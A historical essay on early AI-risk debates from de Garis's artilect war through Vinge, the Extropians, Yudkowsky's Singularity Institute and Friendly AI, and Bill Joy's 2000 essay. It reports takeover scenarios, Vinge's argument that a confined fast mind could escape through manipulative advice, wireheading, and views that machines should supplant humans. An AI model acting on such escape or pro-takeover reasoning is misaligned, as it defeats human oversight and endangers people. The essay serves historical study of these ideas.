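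It isn't obvious that the risk of extermination by artilects would justify a war. If Terrans count only the people alive at the time, a war that is sure to kill half of humanity makes sense only if the artilects would otherwise have a better than even chance of killing everyone. De Garis insisted that extermination was a risk and not a certainty, but he didn't say how large the risk was. Terrans who also count future generations could justify the war with a much smaller probability, because humanity could recover from a war but not from extinction. Critics of existential risk distrust this kind of reasoning, and de Garis's scenario shows why they might, since it leads the Terrans to conclude that they should start a war.

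His evidence that people would divide so bitterly came from his lectures, where he asked audiences to vote. He had expected about 10% to side with the Cosmists, but the votes were close to even. But people who go to a talk about artilects are hardly typical, and voting for the Cosmists in a lecture hall had no consequences for them.

In the draft, de Garis also answered those who hoped to avoid the conflict by merging with the machines. He thought this would work only if everybody changed at the same rate. A grain of sugar, he wrote, has trillions of times the potential computing capacity of a human brain, so a mother who added such a grain to her baby's brain would in effect kill the baby and replace it with an artilect. He expected Terrans to hate these cyborgs as much as artilects and fear them more, because from a distance they couldn't tell a cyborg from a person.

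By 2001 he expected the United States and China to become rivals over the next half century, with neither defence ministry able to let the other get ahead in artificial brains. This forecast has held up better than most of his others. He thought that only a mass political movement could stop the race, and that one might begin when owners of household robots noticed that each new model was cleverer than the last.

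In the same draft, de Garis described himself as the only person so far to say that the rise of AI would probably lead to a major war. That may have been true of scientists, but Samuel Butler had described such a war in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*. The war between the machinists and the anti-machinists killed half the country's population before the anti-machinists won.

### Why he sided with the Cosmists

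For about ten years de Garis presented both cases and declined to choose between them. Then his friends accused him of hypocrisy for expecting humanity to make a choice he wouldn't make himself, and he decided that at heart he was a Cosmist. A 2006 copy of Wikipedia's *Hugo de Garis* quotes him as saying in the *New York Times Magazine* of 1 August 1999 that humans "should not stand in the way of a higher form of evolution".

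His reason was how much humanity would give up by not building artilects. He expected them to be trillions of trillions of times more intelligent than people, and based this on how many operations a computer might perform. In the short 2001 essay, de Garis imagined an asteroid-sized machine that stored one bit on every atom and could perform 10^55 operations a second, compared with about 10^16 for a brain. (The inputs he gives actually multiply to 10^51, which is still far more than a brain.) He admitted that speed and size don't automatically produce intelligence, but he still valued one artilect at a trillion trillion trillion human beings. He concluded that human extinction would be a smaller tragedy than never building one, though he agreed that this sounds monstrous.

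To make the idea easier to accept, de Garis told a story about an alien who visits the earth three billion years ago, when it has only bacteria. The alien alters their DNA so that they can never evolve into anything more complex, which means there will be no plants, animals or Beethoven. Most people feel that the alien did something terrible, even though complex life went on to eat bacteria in enormous numbers. De Garis thought humans would be doing the same if they refused to build artilects.

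The story works partly because its audience already knows how evolution turned out and belongs to the species that produced Beethoven. Nobody knows how building artilects would turn out. It also matters a great deal whether they would be conscious. Good had judged a world of unconscious machines to be worth nothing, but de Garis assumed that artilects could be conscious.

He still wanted the public to be able to overrule him. He described himself in the draft as Terran in public and Cosmist in private, and said that a complete Cosmist would keep quiet and get on with the work. His wife's mother had died at Auschwitz, and the thought of being remembered as the "father of gigadeath" horrified him. He proposed to go on building brains for the next 30 or 40 years, while they were useful and still far from dangerous, and then let humanity decide. But he also argued that commercial and military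 pressure would make artilects almost unstoppable. Each profitable decade of brain building would add to that pressure, so people might be unable to stop by the time they came to decide.

In 2000 it seemed very strange that de Garis was building the thing he warned about. Twenty-five years later the heads of leading AI companies were in much the same position. The large difference was that they wanted people to stay in control, while de Garis was willing to accept the loss of human control and, if necessary, human extinction.

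### Magazines, a debate and a film

In the 1980s de Garis had campaigned in the European media as a "masculist", complaining about women who lived on their husbands' money. By his own count he appeared more than 150 times in half a dozen countries. He wrote that the campaign had taught him he could push a new ideology to journalists, and that he was now doing the same for Cosmism.

The Extropians heard about de Garis's machine before they heard about his war. In November 1996 Broderick told the list, in *de Garis brain project*, about a plan for a brain of a billion artificial neurons by 2001. *Wired* interviewed de Garis in August 1997, and Finney (1997) summarised the interview for the list on the 28th, in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*. De Garis had once suggested a distant planet as a way out of the conflict, but in the war he now described, the Cosmists would flee into space to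 build their artilects and the Terrans would go after them. Finney compared this with Hans Moravec's milder forecast that machines in space would leave the earth alone for a while. He noted that de Garis was still working on a brain of a million neurons, and joked that de Garis had "a ways to go" before his machines took over.

Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at Reading, was giving a similar warning in Britain. In *March of the Machines* (1997), he argued that machines would soon be better than humans at everything and would then take over the world, according to the summary in Times Higher Education's *The latest in silicon implants*. Warwick was already a public figure, partly because he had had a chip implanted in his body. In February 2000, two months before the date on Joy's essay, Humphrys (2000) rebutted the idea in *The Hardest Problem in the History of Science*, a talk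 at London's Institute of Contemporary Arts, singling Warwick out for claiming that AI was easy, would come soon, and might bring extinction or enslavement.

De Garis was often in the newspapers by then. World Wide Words, a website on the origins of English words, traces "artilect" to him and illustrates it with a passage about asteroid-sized artilects from the *Independent* of November 1999. Around the turn of the year, de Garis wrote in *Times Higher Education* that the next century's politics would centre on whether to build godlike brains that "may decide to exterminate us". In January 2000 the Melbourne *Age* reported his fear that his experiments might end the human race. Colvin (2000) forwarded the article to the Extropians that May in *Robokitty and Artificial brain building*.

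On 22 March 2000 de Garis and Warwick debated in Zurich. According to Wikipedia, de Garis asked Warwick which side he was on, and felt a shiver when Warwick said he was against building artilects. It reminded him of how the Bolsheviks and Mensheviks had begun by arguing and Russia had ended up in a civil war. De Garis then announced on his website that he had fired the first shot in the artilect war. Warwick was an odd first opponent, because his own research was on joining people to machines. He called the war a "hellish nightmare", according to *Hugo de Garis* on Knowledge (XXG), a copy of the Wikipedia article.

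Joy, Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil were the main speakers at a public symposium at Stanford University ten days after Zurich. Five other scientists and writers joined them on the panel. The programme did not list de Garis.

For three weeks ending in mid-April, the Discovery Channel filmed de Garis at a First World War cemetery in Ypres, at Bletchley Park and in a bleak part of Spain. The finished film was ten minutes long, and he predicted that it would reach several hundred million people. Bryan Moss, an Extropian, saw it while flicking through satellite channels at two in the morning.

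### The Extropians' verdict

On 22 June 2000, Moss (2000) wrote to the list in *Hugo de Garis* that he had just heard a man on television say that people often asked him whether he was some sort of Frankenstein, and that he thought he was. The post, which ended with "This is all Bill Joy's fault!", also described the film's human skulls and post-apocalyptic scenery and included de Garis's own announcement of it.

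Moss was presumably joking, but the remark shows how quickly people had come to associate such warnings with Joy. Joy probably had little to do with the film. The crew must have started work in late March, and a shoot in three countries takes planning, so the channel had probably chosen its subject before Joy's essay appeared.

Yudkowsky (2000) corrected him nineteen minutes later, writing that de Garis "was doing this long before Bill Joy arrived on the scene". He had no more respect for one than for the other. He found Joy's call to give up dangerous technologies as unrealistic as de Garis's Cosmists and Terrans, and asked, "What planet did these guys grow up on?" He thought both men seemed to enjoy looking concerned in front of television cameras, and he saw "no visible sign" that either really cared about preventing the holocausts he foresaw.

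Yudkowsky was right about the dates, but his charge that de Garis showed no sign of caring was too harsh, since de Garis had at least asked for a conference and a world government in 1989. Still, de Garis enjoyed the media attention and kept building artificial brains.

Yudkowsky had dismissed de Garis before. The previous September, when den Otter posted de Garis's prediction of a war, another member asked which team to join if one thought artilects were "dangerous as all hell" but impossible to stop for ever. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Artilects & stuff*, suggested the "Grown-Ups Team", for people who believed that AIs were even more dangerous than that but still less dangerous than humans. He then complained that de Garis seemed to expect the two sides to settle things in "some sort of planetary debating match" and not by war. He was wrong, and evidently not reading de Garis closely, because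 den Otter's message of the day before had quoted de Garis predicting a war with billions of deaths. Yudkowsky already thought AI was dangerous, but he didn't think de Garis had anything useful to say about it.

Anders Sandberg, another member of the list who later worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was kinder. He thought de Garis was exaggerating and might be making the conflict he feared more likely by setting up the two sides in advance "in a very cartoonish manner", but he credited de Garis with trying to think ahead and wished for some reasoned debate. Moss (2000), in *Re: Hugo de Garis*, thought even this was too generous, because a story about a war did not address the philosophical questions. He was disturbed that anyone would treat a more capable intelligence like a nuclear weapon.

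Atkins (2000), in *Re: Hugo de Garis*, which quotes Sandberg's message, asked how anyone could debate a technology whose outcome nobody could know. He then suggested asking how much of the risk people could manage, how that risk compared with the risk of not developing AI at all, and whom one would prefer to build it first. A thread about de Garis led him to raise these questions, but they are much closer to what the existential-risk community went on to discuss than the debate about Cosmists and Terrans is. Atkins helped Yudkowsky found the Singularity Institute in the summer of 2000.

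### His critics and his influence

Many of de Garis's fellow researchers thought he was harming the field or just telling stories. Knowledge (XXG) quotes the AI researcher Chris Malcolm, who called de Garis's scenario "entertaining science fiction horror stories" that happened to have caught the popular media's attention. Warwick drew similar criticism in December 2000, when Colton and the committee of Britain's largest AI society wrote in *Cyborg off his Christmas tree* (Colton, 2000) that he distorted the image of their subject. They compared his use of computer science to an astrologer's use of astronomy.

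Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that popular books by robotics and AI researchers follow the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which a perfect world replaces a flawed one and people exchange their bodies for better ones. De Garis easily fits this pattern. He called Cosmism a religion compatible with science, and wrote that the prospect of building godlike creatures filled him with religious awe. The resemblance doesn't show that his forecast was wrong, but it may help explain why he was so ready to risk the human race for machines that didn't yet exist.

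Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, defended him in *Hugo de Garis*, a profile from about 2001. When a colleague asked Goertzel whether de Garis was truly insane, he answered, "Certainly not." Goertzel admired de Garis for facing large moral questions when most scientists kept to narrow problems, and he thought the artilect dilemma was real and inescapable. But he found the political forecasts much less convincing than the science, and suspected that any future world war would be about religion, money and national pride. He also thought de Garis's contradictions were far worse than Joy's, because Joy worked on technology only indirectly related to what he feared.

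De Garis later joined Novamente, Goertzel's AI company, and found a lasting audience among people trying to build general AI. Twenty years after he had asked for a world conference, he debated the artilect war with J. Storrs Hall, the president of the Foresight Institute, at the second conference on artificial general intelligence (IEET, *Debate on AGI*, 2009).

The people who organised against the danger show much less sign of his influence. Yudkowsky knew of his ideas by 1999 and dismissed them. Stuart Russell, the author of a standard AI textbook, co-wrote *TASRA*, which leaves de Garis out of its short history. It is unclear what Bostrom thought of him. Citations would not settle whether de Garis influenced these people, since they could have learned from his arguments without wishing to cite him. But they could also have found everything they needed in the work of Good, Moravec and Vinge,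 which was less embarrassing to cite.

Around 2000, de Garis spent about a year trying to persuade the philosopher Peter Singer, whose work later helped inspire effective altruism, to write a book on "artilect ethics". Singer declined, saying he wasn't sure where to place de Garis between "total flake" and "genius ahead of his time". De Garis printed this reply in his own draft as an example of his credibility problem.

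His record as an engineer can't have helped his credibility. He had promised a brain of a billion neurons by 2001. That year his machine could handle about 75 million, and he admitted that he still had no artificial brain to show. His laboratory in Brussels went bankrupt that June. In 2006, Wikipedia reported that no intelligent system was known to have come out of the project. De Garis pointed out, correctly, that his warning did not depend on his machine, because others would succeed if he failed. But journalists had listened to him in large part because of his standing as a brain builder, and each missed deadline weakened that standing.

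In February 2001 de Garis bet that the artilect debate would be "on everyone's mind" within a few years, but this did not happen. He had reached newspapers and television in several countries before Bill Joy wrote about the subject in *Wired*, but many people treated Joy's essay as news. The Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, remarked that anyone who spent much time on the internet already knew such "shrill prophecies", but "not from a man like Joy".

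## Vernor Vinge, the Extropians list and the Singularity Institute, 1991 to 2005

Many of the people who shared such predictions online in the 1990s came from a circle interested in nanotechnology. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described molecule-sized machines that would build things atom by atom. They might cure diseases and make almost any product cheaply, but they might also copy themselves, so a mistake or a malicious design could be catastrophic. That year Drexler and Christine Peterson started the Foresight Institute in California to help society prepare for the technology, which did not yet exist and which they both wanted. AI was a side topic there, so the institute wasn't the association I. J. Good had asked for in 1970, but it showed that enthusiasts for a technology could organise early around its dangers.

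Robin Hanson moved to California in 1984, worked on AI for Lockheed and NASA, and later became an economist. He got to know the programmers of Project Xanadu, a long-running attempt to build a worldwide system of linked documents, and through them met Drexler, who showed him an early draft of the book. The group talked about AI, nanotechnology and cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. Hanson and many of the Xanadu group joined the Extropians mailing list when it opened in 1991.

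Nick Bostrom joined the Extropians list in 1995, soon after his first degree, and learned there about AI and "uploading", or copying a human mind into a computer. Eliezer Yudkowsky became one of the most active members as a teenager. Anders Sandberg and Ben Goertzel also took part, as did Peter Thiel, who later gave money to the cause, and Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks.

### Vinge's argument of 1993

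Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, had been speaking about a coming "singularity" since the 1980s. In March 1993 he set out the argument in a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, and a magazine printed a slightly different version that winter. He let anyone copy the text for free, provided they copied all of it, which made it easy to pass around online.

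In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if such intelligence emerged before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge saw four ways superhuman intelligence could arise. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent by themselves. A large network might "wake up" together with its users. People might connect so closely to their computers that the combination counted as superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. The first three depended on better computer hardware, and hardware had been improving steadily for decades.

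Vinge took the idea of runaway growth in intelligence from Good's 1965 paper, but complained that Good had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences". He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. The complaint was a little unfair, because Good had raised the possibility of extermination in 1959 and discussed it at length in 1970, but Vinge cited only the 1965 paper.

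Drexler also expected superhuman intelligence and thought it dangerous. He proposed confining the machines physically or building rules into them, so that people could examine and safely use their results, but Vinge thought neither method would work.

Vinge argued against confinement by asking his readers to imagine being locked in a house with only a narrow data link to their masters, who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would get through a year of thinking in about half a minute of the masters' time. Over a few such years, Vinge argued, anyone could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. The masters could ignore all the advice, but then they would have no reason to keep the machine. Vinge called a mind that was merely faster, like this prisoner's, "weak superhumanity". He thought a mind of a better kind would be far stranger, just as a thousand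 years of a dog's thoughts might never add up to one human insight.

Vinge argued that competition would undermine built-in safety rules. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less capable than one without them, so people would buy the dangerous version instead. Even rules that worked perfectly might therefore fail to protect anyone.

Competition was also why he thought nobody could prevent the Singularity. Even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear" of it, he wrote, progress would continue. Each advance in automation brought such great economic, military and even artistic advantages that a country banning it would only ensure that someone else got it first.

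This fits awkwardly with his doubts about control. If nobody can control a superhuman machine, whoever builds it first wins nothing, and a government that understood this would have no reason to race. The best reply on Vinge's behalf is that the advantage comes from all the earlier machines, and nobody knows which of them is the last safe one. He suggested that the decisive step might surprise even the researchers who took it, and imagined them protesting that they "were just tweaking some parameters".

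Vinge considered that the Singularity might never happen. At a workshop in 1992, some participants thought that the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people assumed, and that computers might therefore fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. If the second group was right, Vinge thought, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because people couldn't manage the complexity of designing it, and no machine would ever become aware.

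If the singularity did happen, Vinge thought human extinction was one possibility, and he wasn't sure it was the worst. Superhuman minds might keep minds of roughly human ability as components, much as people keep working animals. He had hoped that improving human intelligence would be safer than building AI, but by the end of the paper he no longer felt able to say so. Humans evolved through millions of years of deadly competition, and a mind designed from scratch might turn out kinder.

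The most useful passage for the later movement is about what people could still do. Vinge compared the Singularity to an avalanche, which even a small thing can set off. He argued that people couldn't prevent it, but that they would start it and so could choose its initial conditions. He admitted that the right way to guide it might not be clear. A reader who accepted the whole argument would conclude that campaigning for a ban was a waste of time, and that the only useful work was on how the first superhuman mind would be made.

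### Hanson's symposium

Conversations about the Singularity tended to wander, so in the summer of 1998 Hanson set out to hold a more focused one. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea in up to 1,500 words each. Thirteen did, according to Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. The invitees who did not comment included Good, Drexler, Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec. Vinge replied to each comment, and then anyone could join a two-week debate on the Extropians list that September.

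Most of the argument was about speed. Hanson thought people were imagining an engineer who makes himself 1% smarter, uses the extra intelligence to do it again sooner, and so on without limit. This works only if the next 1% is always as easy as the last, and people usually make the easiest improvements first. Good's argument relies on the same assumption. Hanson pointed out that average IQ scores had risen steadily for a century without accelerating, and that computers had helped engineers for decades without making chips improve any faster. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, had estimated from historical trends that the world economy might switch to a much faster mode of growth in about 150 years.

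Hal Finney replied that within a few decades the world's computers would have more total power than all its brains, and would later have millions of times more. Hanson granted this for the sake of argument and worked out that the economy might then double every two years. That would be astonishing by ordinary standards, but he wasn't sure it was fast enough to match Vinge's description of everything changing in a month or two, or even a day or two. Max More, a leading Extropian, added that a very fast mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results.

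They also argued about whether the world after the Singularity was *unknowable*, as Vinge liked to say. Sandberg had complained that the word ended discussion the way "It is the Will of God" does. Finney observed that even insects can predict people in the ways that matter to them, such as when a butterfly flies off before someone can catch it (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998).

Bostrom's objection mattered more for what came later. He wrote that if nobody can know anything about the world after the Singularity, nobody has any reason to try to make it turn out well, because they can't tell what effect their efforts will have. So although Vinge's essay gave the list its subject, anyone who wanted to work on making superintelligence safe had to reject his claim that the world after the Singularity was unknowable. Vinge replied that his intuition still favoured that claim, but that he had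 no decisive argument for it and was surer of the milder claim that progress would become harder to understand than before. He also said that if the change came slowly, it would be "a matter of life and death" to think about what superhumans might be like.

In the same comment, Bostrom also argued that a sufficiently intelligent being would keep its most basic values, whatever they were, rather than rebel and adopt some worthier purpose. This idea became central to the field. He thought a superintelligence could plausibly have the sole purpose of turning the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, and he later became famous for a similar example about paper clips. But in 1998 this possibility did not worry him much, because he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build such a thing and thought a superintelligence could end up with unintended values only through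 a serious mistake.

Sandberg doubted that superintelligence would give its first owner unlimited power. The United States built the atomic bomb first but couldn't stop others from building one. He expected superintelligence, too, to arrive amid earlier prototypes and competing groups.

Vinge said that a slow transition would be much safer and that he hoped for one. Yet when he ranked the possibilities for the list, he put a very fast one first. His second possibility was that there would be no Singularity, because people would never learn to manage really complex software. He also sketched a scenario in which two countries with military AI programmes each believe that whoever gets there first will win for good. They spy on each other, the race speeds up, and in the final hours they take enormous risks. He thought this "might be a real extinction event".

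On 16 September, Hanson gave up on his focused discussion, writing "O.K. Uncle." He had assumed that Vinge had a specific enough theory to hold everyone's attention, but Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come when superhumans arrived. Two days later, in an exchange with Yudkowsky, Hanson (1998) asked in *Singularity* why, if so many people believed in a very fast Singularity, he could find no coherent analysis that had gone through editorial review. The question was fair, and it stayed awkward for years because the movement still did most of its thinking on mailing lists and websites.

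### Vinge's youngest convert

In a 2012 history, Luke Muehlhauser judged that Vinge had probably done more than anyone else to spur discussion of AI risk, especially on the Extropians list. Muehlhauser was not neutral, since he was running the Singularity Institute at the time and apologised in the history for giving more space to Yudkowsky, his colleague and the institute's founder, than to Hanson or Bostrom. But Vinge was not his colleague, and the list's 1998 debate supports the verdict, since members were still arguing line by line over Vinge's 1993 paper.

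In his comment for Hanson's symposium, Yudkowsky wrote that he had learned how he would spend the rest of his life the moment he read *True Names*. The passage that converted him is in a 1987 collection of Vinge's stories, not in Vinge's paper for NASA's symposium. He had already come across transhumanist ideas at eleven, in a popular science book, and might have ended up in the same place without Vinge. He didn't regard the idea as belonging to anyone, and told Hanson during Hanson's symposium that Vinge hadn't invented the Singularity but had "noticed it".

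Yudkowsky was seventeen when he announced the essay "Staring into the Singularity" to the list on 18 November 1996. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, described it as containing the "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible. *Nanotechnology*, a message promoting the essay that month, warned its recipient that human history would end in less than thirty years and put the Singularity at about 2025.

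He didn't think this was safe. In his 1998 comment he wrote that he did not know whether superintelligences would improve people or take them apart for spare atoms, and that in a choice between "Us or Them" he would side with the superintelligences. He reasoned that if moral questions have true answers, a superintelligence will be better than people at finding them and more likely to act on them. If it exterminated humanity, he argued, its reasons would be so good that its victims would have agreed, had they been clever enough. He allowed that morality might instead be a product of human evolution, with no truth for a machine to discover, in which case he "could be suicidally wrong".

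Yudkowsky therefore thought programmers should not give an AI goals of their own choosing. He argued that an order to serve humans is dangerous because the machine might come to count robots as "humans" or extermination as "serving". He also argued that an AI that worked out its goals by logic alone would stop if the logic failed, whereas one with imposed goals would carry on. So he had already seen that words are a poor way to give a machine a purpose. Norbert Wiener had worried about the same problem in 1959, but he concluded that people must get the purpose right.

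Vinge replied that he felt "great emotional resonance" with this, and that the feeling made him wary. Yudkowsky had argued that the Singularity was both good and inevitable, and Vinge noted that many of the most successful ideologies had made the same two claims, whether or not they were true. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013), which reprinted the symposium for a book, included eight of the thirteen commentators but not Yudkowsky.

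### An institute to bring the Singularity closer

At a Foresight Institute gathering in May 2000, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel talked with Yudkowsky about starting an organisation. With their funding, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July. He was twenty and had never been to university. Bill Joy's essay in *Wired*, published that spring, may or may not have influenced the founding.

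The institute's original purpose was to speed up the development of AI. In 2012, Muehlhauser described the May conversation as being about an organisation that would specialise in AI safety, but Yudkowsky's writing from 2000 gives a different impression. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) set out to describe the technologies and efforts needed to get from the present to a smarter-than-human intelligence, and he wished his readers a "Singularity-promoting read".

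Yudkowsky, however, thought it was safer to build superintelligence quickly. In 1998 he had predicted that a dangerous period, perhaps a generation long, would come before superintelligence, and that the threat of war with nanotechnology would make nuclear annihilation "look sane". He thought a fast route through AI would avoid that period. In 1999 he told the Extropians that AIs were very dangerous, but less dangerous than humans. He had learned from Drexler's circle to fear self-copying weapons, and his case for hurrying depended on his trust that a superintelligence would be good.

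Around the same time, Yudkowsky started his own mailing list, SL4. The name stood for "Shock Level 4", the top of a scale he had devised for how strange a future people could contemplate without alarm. Members could discuss AI there without competing for attention with cryonics or the Extropians' other interests.

### Friendly AI

Between 1998 and 2001, and apparently by 2000, Yudkowsky gave up the idea that an AI should find its own purpose. In mid-1998 he was still telling programmers never to try to control an AI "except with truthful logic". By 2000 he had expanded "Coding a Transhuman AI", a long technical essay he had begun in response to the symposium, to include ideas about how to make a superintelligence friendly. In 2001 he published the book-length *Creating Friendly AI*, in which he treated AI as an existential risk and asked how to design its goals.

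Yudkowsky seems to have stopped wanting to rush to superintelligence later. The surviving copy of *The Plan to Singularity*, dated 25 April 2001, still describes how to reach the Singularity, and the institute turned to identifying and managing the risks only in about 2005. Dating the organised effort against AI risk to July 2000 therefore means including some years when its founder thought the world needed superintelligence soon.

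He used the term *Friendly AI* for a self-improving AI that stays benevolent to humans. He argued that people might not get a second chance with a self-improving AI, so they would have to foresee how it could go wrong instead of learning by trial and error.

One of these was *wireheading*, named after experiments in which animals press a lever to stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains. An AI that receives a signal when it does well might seize control of the signal and stop doing anything useful. Another was *subgoal stomp*, in which a subgoal replaces the goal it was meant to serve. For example, an AI meant to keep patients healthy might learn that collecting medical records helps, come to value the records for their own sake, and go on collecting them even when that harms the patients.

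Yudkowsky also had proposals for coping with the programmers' own mistakes. Under what he called *external reference semantics*, an AI would treat its programmers' description of its goal as evidence about the goal rather than as the goal itself, much as a student knows that her lecture notes are a record of the subject and may contain errors. An AI built this way would want its programmers to correct it. Under *causal validity semantics*, it would also examine how it came to have a goal. If a typing error had produced the goal, the AI would regard the goal as an error too.

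This was an attempt to solve the problem Hugo de Garis had raised in 1989, when he asked how a machine's sympathy for people could survive its changes to itself. Yudkowsky had dismissed de Garis in 1999, but within two years he was working on much the same question. His proposals don't settle it, because an AI will want to correct its goals only if it already cares what its programmers meant, and somebody has to build that in correctly. But he was trying to engineer a solution to a problem that earlier writers had mostly just warned about.

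Another idea in the work was *selective support*, which means helping protective technologies along first so that they arrive before dangerous ones. Bostrom called this "differential technological development" in 2002, and the movement still uses it as an alternative to trying to stop technology altogether.

### What he could have cited

Muehlhauser called *Creating Friendly AI* both frustrating and brilliant. It frustrated him partly because Yudkowsky made up his own vocabulary and cited almost none of the relevant literature. Muehlhauser listed more than thirty earlier works that Yudkowsky could have used, including Good's warnings of 1959 and 1970 and a 1982 paper by Good. The 1982 paper proposed giving a machine many examples of behaviour that people called ethical, along with discussions of ethics, and letting it form a general theory from them. Such a machine would learn what people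 value without anyone having to write it down, which is close to what Yudkowsky wanted and to what many alignment researchers later tried.

As late as January 2006, Yudkowsky wrote that as far as he could tell "there are no existing major works to cite". He was wrong, but the mistake was easy to make because the early warnings were scattered. Even Vinge, who admired Good, seems to have known only part of what Good had written. The people who built the movement therefore believed they were starting nearly from scratch, and their followers often repeated this.

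The list and the institute also contributed ideas. Good had stated the right aim for the machines in one sentence, but he hadn't asked what would happen if the machine later rewrote itself, or if the person who entered the aim made a mistake. Yudkowsky devoted a book to such questions, and he and Bostrom had colleagues who argued with them about the answers every day.

Two of those colleagues praised the work, though both already belonged to the circle. Goertzel called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in years, and Drexler said it had begun to fill one of the greatest blank spots in the picture of humanity's future. University researchers had begun to study how to make ordinary machines behave ethically, under names such as "machine ethics", but they and the institute took little notice of each other.

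For several years the institute did little more than pay for Yudkowsky's research. In 2004 it hired an executive director, Tyler Emerson, who recruited Bostrom and the Foresight Institute's Christine Peterson as advisers. That year Yudkowsky proposed that a Friendly AI should aim for what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, an idea he called "coherent extrapolated volition".

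The institute began operating in Silicon Valley in 2005. Yudkowsky later advised readers to forget the word "Singularity", which he thought had picked up too many unsavoury associations, but the institute kept it in its name until January 2013.

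## Bill Joy's Wired essay of April 2000

In April 2000, a few months before Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, *Wired* magazine printed a long warning about new technology by Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer company. It almost certainly reached more people than all the Extropians' writing combined. Joy had led the design of the version of the Unix operating system that universities used and had co-chaired a committee that advised President Clinton on information technology, so nobody could easily dismiss him as an enemy of computers. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) wrote that the warnings were not entirely new and drew so much attention because of Joy's standing. He compared the reaction to the stir that the financier George Soros caused with vague criticisms of capitalism.

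### From a hotel bar to a magazine cover

Joy dated his unease to a conversation in the autumn of 1998. He was sitting in a hotel bar at a technology conference with John Searle, a philosopher who studied consciousness, when Ray Kurzweil came over and resumed his argument with Searle from a panel. Kurzweil said technology would improve faster and faster until people became robots or merged with them. Searle answered that this couldn't happen, because robots could not be conscious. Joy had always treated such talk as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record as an inventor.

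Kurzweil gave Joy part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a forthcoming book in which people gain near immortality by becoming one with their machines. Joy felt sure the book understated the dangers. He was most troubled by a passage Kurzweil had quoted from someone else, about what would happen if computer scientists built machines that could do everything better than people.

The writer of the passage considered two cases. In the first, the machines make all the decisions. People keep following the machines' advice because it gives better results, until society becomes too complicated for any human to run and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". This happens without people deliberately handing over power or the machines seizing it. In the second, a small elite controls the machines and no longer needs anybody else's work. The elite might kill everyone else, persuade them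 to have fewer children until they died out, or look after them like domestic animals.

The writer was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whom Kurzweil named only on the next page. Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's, the computer scientist David Gelernter. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the reasoning. Joy began giving friends the book and watching their reactions when they learned who wrote the passage.

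Around the same time, Joy found *Robot*, a new book by Hans Moravec. Moravec wrote that when a land bridge joined North and South America, mammals from the north displaced almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. He expected robots to do the same to people in a completely free market. Robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. Moravec added that governments could tax the robots and use the proceeds to keep people comfortable, perhaps for a long while.

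Joy then flew to Los Angeles for dinner with Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer whose knowledge he respected more than anyone's. Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. This did not reassure Joy, who had seen Hillis quoted in Kurzweil's book as saying he would take a silicon body if it let him live to 200.

In the summer of 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told Joy that circuits made of single molecules had become practical. Joy had expected chips to approach their physical limits in about 2010. Now he thought they could keep improving for another thirty years, which would make the computers of 2030 about a million times as powerful as those of 2000. The news also led him to reread Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, which he had enjoyed in the 1980s. He was dismayed to find how little he remembered of its long section on dangers.

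On 2 October 1999 Joy gave a short talk on these subjects to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which had just elected him. The Academy could not print it until *Wired* had run the expanded version. *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (Joy, 2000), the printed talk, already warned that small groups would be able to use very powerful technologies. But Joy expected machines more intelligent than people only at some point in the next century, and he asked only for a discussion of what humanity wanted to become. The talk does not include the demand that made the essay notorious, that people give up some kinds of research.

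### Copying, knowledge and relinquishment

Joy argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which he called GNR, differed from older technologies because their products could copy themselves. A bomb goes off only once, but "one bot can become many, and quickly get out of control". Joy had worked on computer networks for 25 years and knew that runaway copying there could at worst bring down a network, but he thought it could do much more harm in the physical world.

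Joy feared that genetics could lead to a plague like the one in Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, which a molecular biologist releases after his family is murdered. He feared that nanotechnology could produce what enthusiasts called "gray goo", Drexler's idea of tough artificial bacteria that outcompete real ones and turn the living world to dust within days. He also feared that robotics could create a new species that would replace humanity.

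He also thought that far more people would be able to cause a disaster. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and secret information, and chemical and biological weapons have usually required large programmes. Joy expected GNR to require only knowledge and called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Governments had developed the older weapons in their own laboratories, whereas companies were developing GNR for sale and had nothing to gain from publicising the dangers.

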